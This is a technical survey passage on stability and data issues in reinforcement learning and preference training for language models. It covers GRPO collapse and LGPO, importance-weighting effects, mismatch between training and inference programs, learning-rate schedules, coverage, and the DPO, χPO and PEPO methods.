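Dr. GRPO, which unlike GRPO does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, was an exception to the result for clipping. Its final reward after 300 steps was 0.74, compared with 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang, Kim and colleagues attribute the exception to smaller updates. In the earlier example with seven correct responses out of eight, the wrong response's advantage would be −0.88 instead of −2.65. They leave open whether Dr. GRPO would stay stable without clipping in longer runs. Another method without ratios or clipping,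 modelled on one that had worked elsewhere, collapsed within 120 to 180 steps in both runs unless they added a strong KL penalty.

### Which responses caused the collapse

Likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO) uses neither importance ratios nor clipping. It drops every response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above 0.86 under the current model. In the paper that introduced it, LGPO stayed stable in fully on-policy training, whereas GRPO with a weak KL penalty crashed to zero reward around step 900.

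Dropping random responses at the same rate led to collapse within 100 steps, so the choice of responses mattered. Dropping only the high-probability responses with positive advantages also led to collapse. The high-probability responses with negative advantages must therefore have contributed to the collapse. One explanation Zhang, Kim and colleagues offer is that GRPO penalizes the correct steps within failed responses. This would be interference, which can occur without noise.

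Their other explanation is a theorem that changing one response's probability p by a small amount δ changes the whole distribution by a KL divergence of at least about δ²/(2p(1 − p)). For the same change in probability, this minimum divergence is about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. But a fixed step on a logit moves a probability of 0.99 only about a 25th as far as one of 0.5, so the theorem doesn't show that highly probable responses produce the largest changes in practice. Zhang, Kim and colleagues argue that the Adam optimizer offsets much of this difference by rescaling small gradients.

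LGPO also worked with somewhat older data. Its final reward was 0.76 with both 8 and 16 updates per batch, while GRPO's was 0.72 with 8 and 0.66 with 16. Zhang, Kim and colleagues still expect LGPO to deteriorate when the data are old enough. They tested only models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on tasks with checkable answers.

### Limiting one tail

Setting every ratio to 1 removes both the large weights and the small ones. To separate their effects, a researcher can do one run that only caps ratios at 1 and another that only raises ratios below 1 to 1. If capping restores stability, large weights were probably the problem. If raising the small ratios causes collapse, those ratios had been limiting the size of the updates on negative examples.

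The floor can help positive examples and harm negative ones, so it should be applied to each group in a separate run. Either limit also changes the total weight, so the weights need to be rescaled by a constant chosen at the start.

### When weights stop having an effect

Changing the weights may make no difference because training has gone on too long. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of test images labelled as dogs.

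The same happened with BERT, a language model, on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the effect took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four. Removing examples from one class changed the final image predictions, although reweighting did not.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) showed theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that if a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the usual losses converges to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and the copies don't move the boundary.

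Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the effect to the shape of the loss. With the logistic loss, an example with weight w and a large margin m has a gradient magnitude of about w × e⁻ᵐ. An example with weight 256 therefore needs a margin only 5.5 larger than one with weight 1 for their gradients to be equal in size, a difference that is large when margins are around 10 but small when they are around 100. With a loss of 1/m, the gradient magnitude is w/m², so the heavier example needs a margin 16 times as large throughout training. In their experiments, losses that fall slowly like this gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy, the standard classification loss.

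Penalizing large parameters also restores some of the importance weights' influence, because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that the squared (L2) penalty restored some influence but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern on the same image dataset.

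DPO also uses a logistic loss, so fixed weights on preference pairs should lose influence if training continues until the model orders every pair correctly by a wide margin. Preference training usually stops long before 100 passes, so the effect may be slight. The theory doesn't cover weights that change with the model's probabilities, as in NPO and TOPR. A comparison of two weightings should still include early checkpoints, because the influence of fixed weights may fade later in training.

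### Mismatch and the learning rate

Zhang, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that runs with one update per batch may still be slightly off-policy, because the generating and training programs compute different probabilities. In their fully on-policy run, the importance ratio was still exactly 1, because the training program computed both the numerator and the denominator. Equal weights add no variance, so if the mismatch between the programs caused the collapse, it did so through bias.

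*Zero-Mismatch Reference* makes this objection plausible, because matching the two programs prevented a collapse in another run with one update per batch. But in the ablation, LGPO stayed stable without any correction for mismatch, even though it dropped the responses the model was surest of, on which the two programs usually agree best. So mismatch alone doesn't seem to explain the collapse.

*Beyond Precision* treats the mismatch between the training and inference programs as an optimization problem. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with one update per batch, validation accuracy collapsed at about step 300 and the disagreement between the two programs rose sharply. Most corrections based on importance ratios only delayed the collapse. Truncating token ratios at 2 prevented it, so a correction can matter when the ratio compares the two programs instead of two versions of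 the model. Switching from BF16 to the more precise FP16 number format didn't help. Training on a quarter of the problems did not make the collapse happen earlier, which is evidence that a shortage of problems did not cause it.

Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the disagreement small. The usual analysis of gradient descent gives a reason. Progress per step is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the penalty for an inaccurate gradient is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Ten times as many steps at a tenth of the rate therefore make about the same progress with a tenth of the total penalty. A comparison of two learning rates should match the runs by progress rather than step number, because a run that reaches the same bad state after ten times as many steps has only slowed down.

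Using a low learning rate from the start wastes time, so the team lowered the rate during training. The average response length roughly tripled within a few steps, at about step 110 for the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 for the 8-billion-parameter model, well before the collapse. *Beyond Precision* proves that the bias from mismatch is at most a constant times the squared length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. Each interval is about 1.8 times the step number at which the length surged.

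On the smaller model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, but an interval of 250 only delayed it. On the larger model, an interval of 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two models, so it is a rule of thumb. The schedule also stabilized the FP16 run and a run that masked extreme token ratios, which had collapsed without it.

The team infers that noise was growing because the gradient grew, when the true gradient should shrink as the model fits its data. This evidence is indirect, and comparing the gradients of two halves of a batch would measure the noise directly. The penalty in the analysis includes squared bias as well as variance, so a recovery at a lower learning rate doesn't identify variance as the cause. Either matching software or smaller steps can prevent this kind of collapse, so it may require both a software mismatch and large steps.

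### Responses missing from the data

Theorists measure how well a dataset covers a policy π with a coverage coefficient, the average of π(y)/μ(y) over responses sampled from π, where μ is the behaviour policy. This equals the second moment of the importance ratios under μ, so poor coverage and high importance-weight variance are closely related, but they call for different remedies. A cap can limit the influence of a rare response that is in the data, but a response missing from the data has no weight to adjust.

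*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows the consequences for DPO in an example with four possible responses. The reference model writes 100 preference pairs. It gives a decent response half the time, a common bad one 49% of the time, and each of two rare ones 0.5% of the time. One rare response is excellent and the other is worthless, but the learner doesn't know which is which. About 13% of such datasets contain neither. The table shows the policies that result at β = 0.1 if the learner then guesses wrong about which rare response is excellent.

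| Response | True reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decent | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0.5% | Under 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Rare, worthless | 0 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Expected reward | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Both responses in the data have lost probability under DPO, including the one people preferred. Huang and colleagues point out that this is likelihood displacement. It happens here because the model extrapolates from the responses it has seen to one it has not. Reweighting cannot prevent it, because both guesses about the unseen response give every recorded pair the same loss, so their totals are equal under any weighting. Ten times as many pairs would almost certainly include a rare response and show which guess is right, but only because the reference model sometimes writes such responses.

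χPO, their alternative, replaces log r in the DPO loss with r + log r, where r is the ratio to the reference model. The added term makes very large ratios costly. The worthless response becomes 119 times more likely under DPO but only about 6 times under χPO. A larger β would also help DPO in this example, though Huang and colleagues construct another in which no β works well.

χPO can provably compete with any policy that the data cover well. The corresponding DPO guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, so that guarantee is almost useless for language models. The proof for χPO assumes that the reference model generated the data.

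In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose PEPO, a method that does not require the data distribution to be known. PEPO trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which all of them assign high probability. The models are likely to disagree about responses that the data barely cover, so PEPO tends not to favour them. The proof that this avoids over-optimization covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, with a separate value for each.

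PEPO was tested on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes and then fell considerably, while PEPO's levelled off once it used two or three models. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not select its best checkpoint. At their best checkpoints on Llama 3.1 8B, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons and χPO won 70.7%.

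### Adding fresh samples

New responses from the current model can fill gaps in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a theorem that DPO needs data covering every possible response to be sure of reaching the best policy, whereas online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to reach an error of ε in the worst case, a method restricted to pairs from the initial model needs a number of pairs proportional to 1/ε², while DPO that collects new pairs after each update needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and 4.6.

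The rate is faster because each update moves the model closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better and the model learns more from it. The proof assumes a simple type of model, accurate preference labels and batches above a minimum size. The minimum is larger when initial coverage is worse. With smaller batches, fresh samples may not help even when missing coverage is the problem.

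To test for missing coverage, a team can add newly generated pairs in one run and the same number of new pairs from the original source in another. If both runs improve equally, the original dataset was probably too small. If only the newly generated pairs help, missing coverage is a likely cause, though the improvement could also come from these pairs bringing the ratios back towards 1. Repeating the run with all ratios set to 1 separates the two explanations. Newly generated pairs don't remove interference, because correct solutions can lose probability even when the model trains on solutions it has just written.
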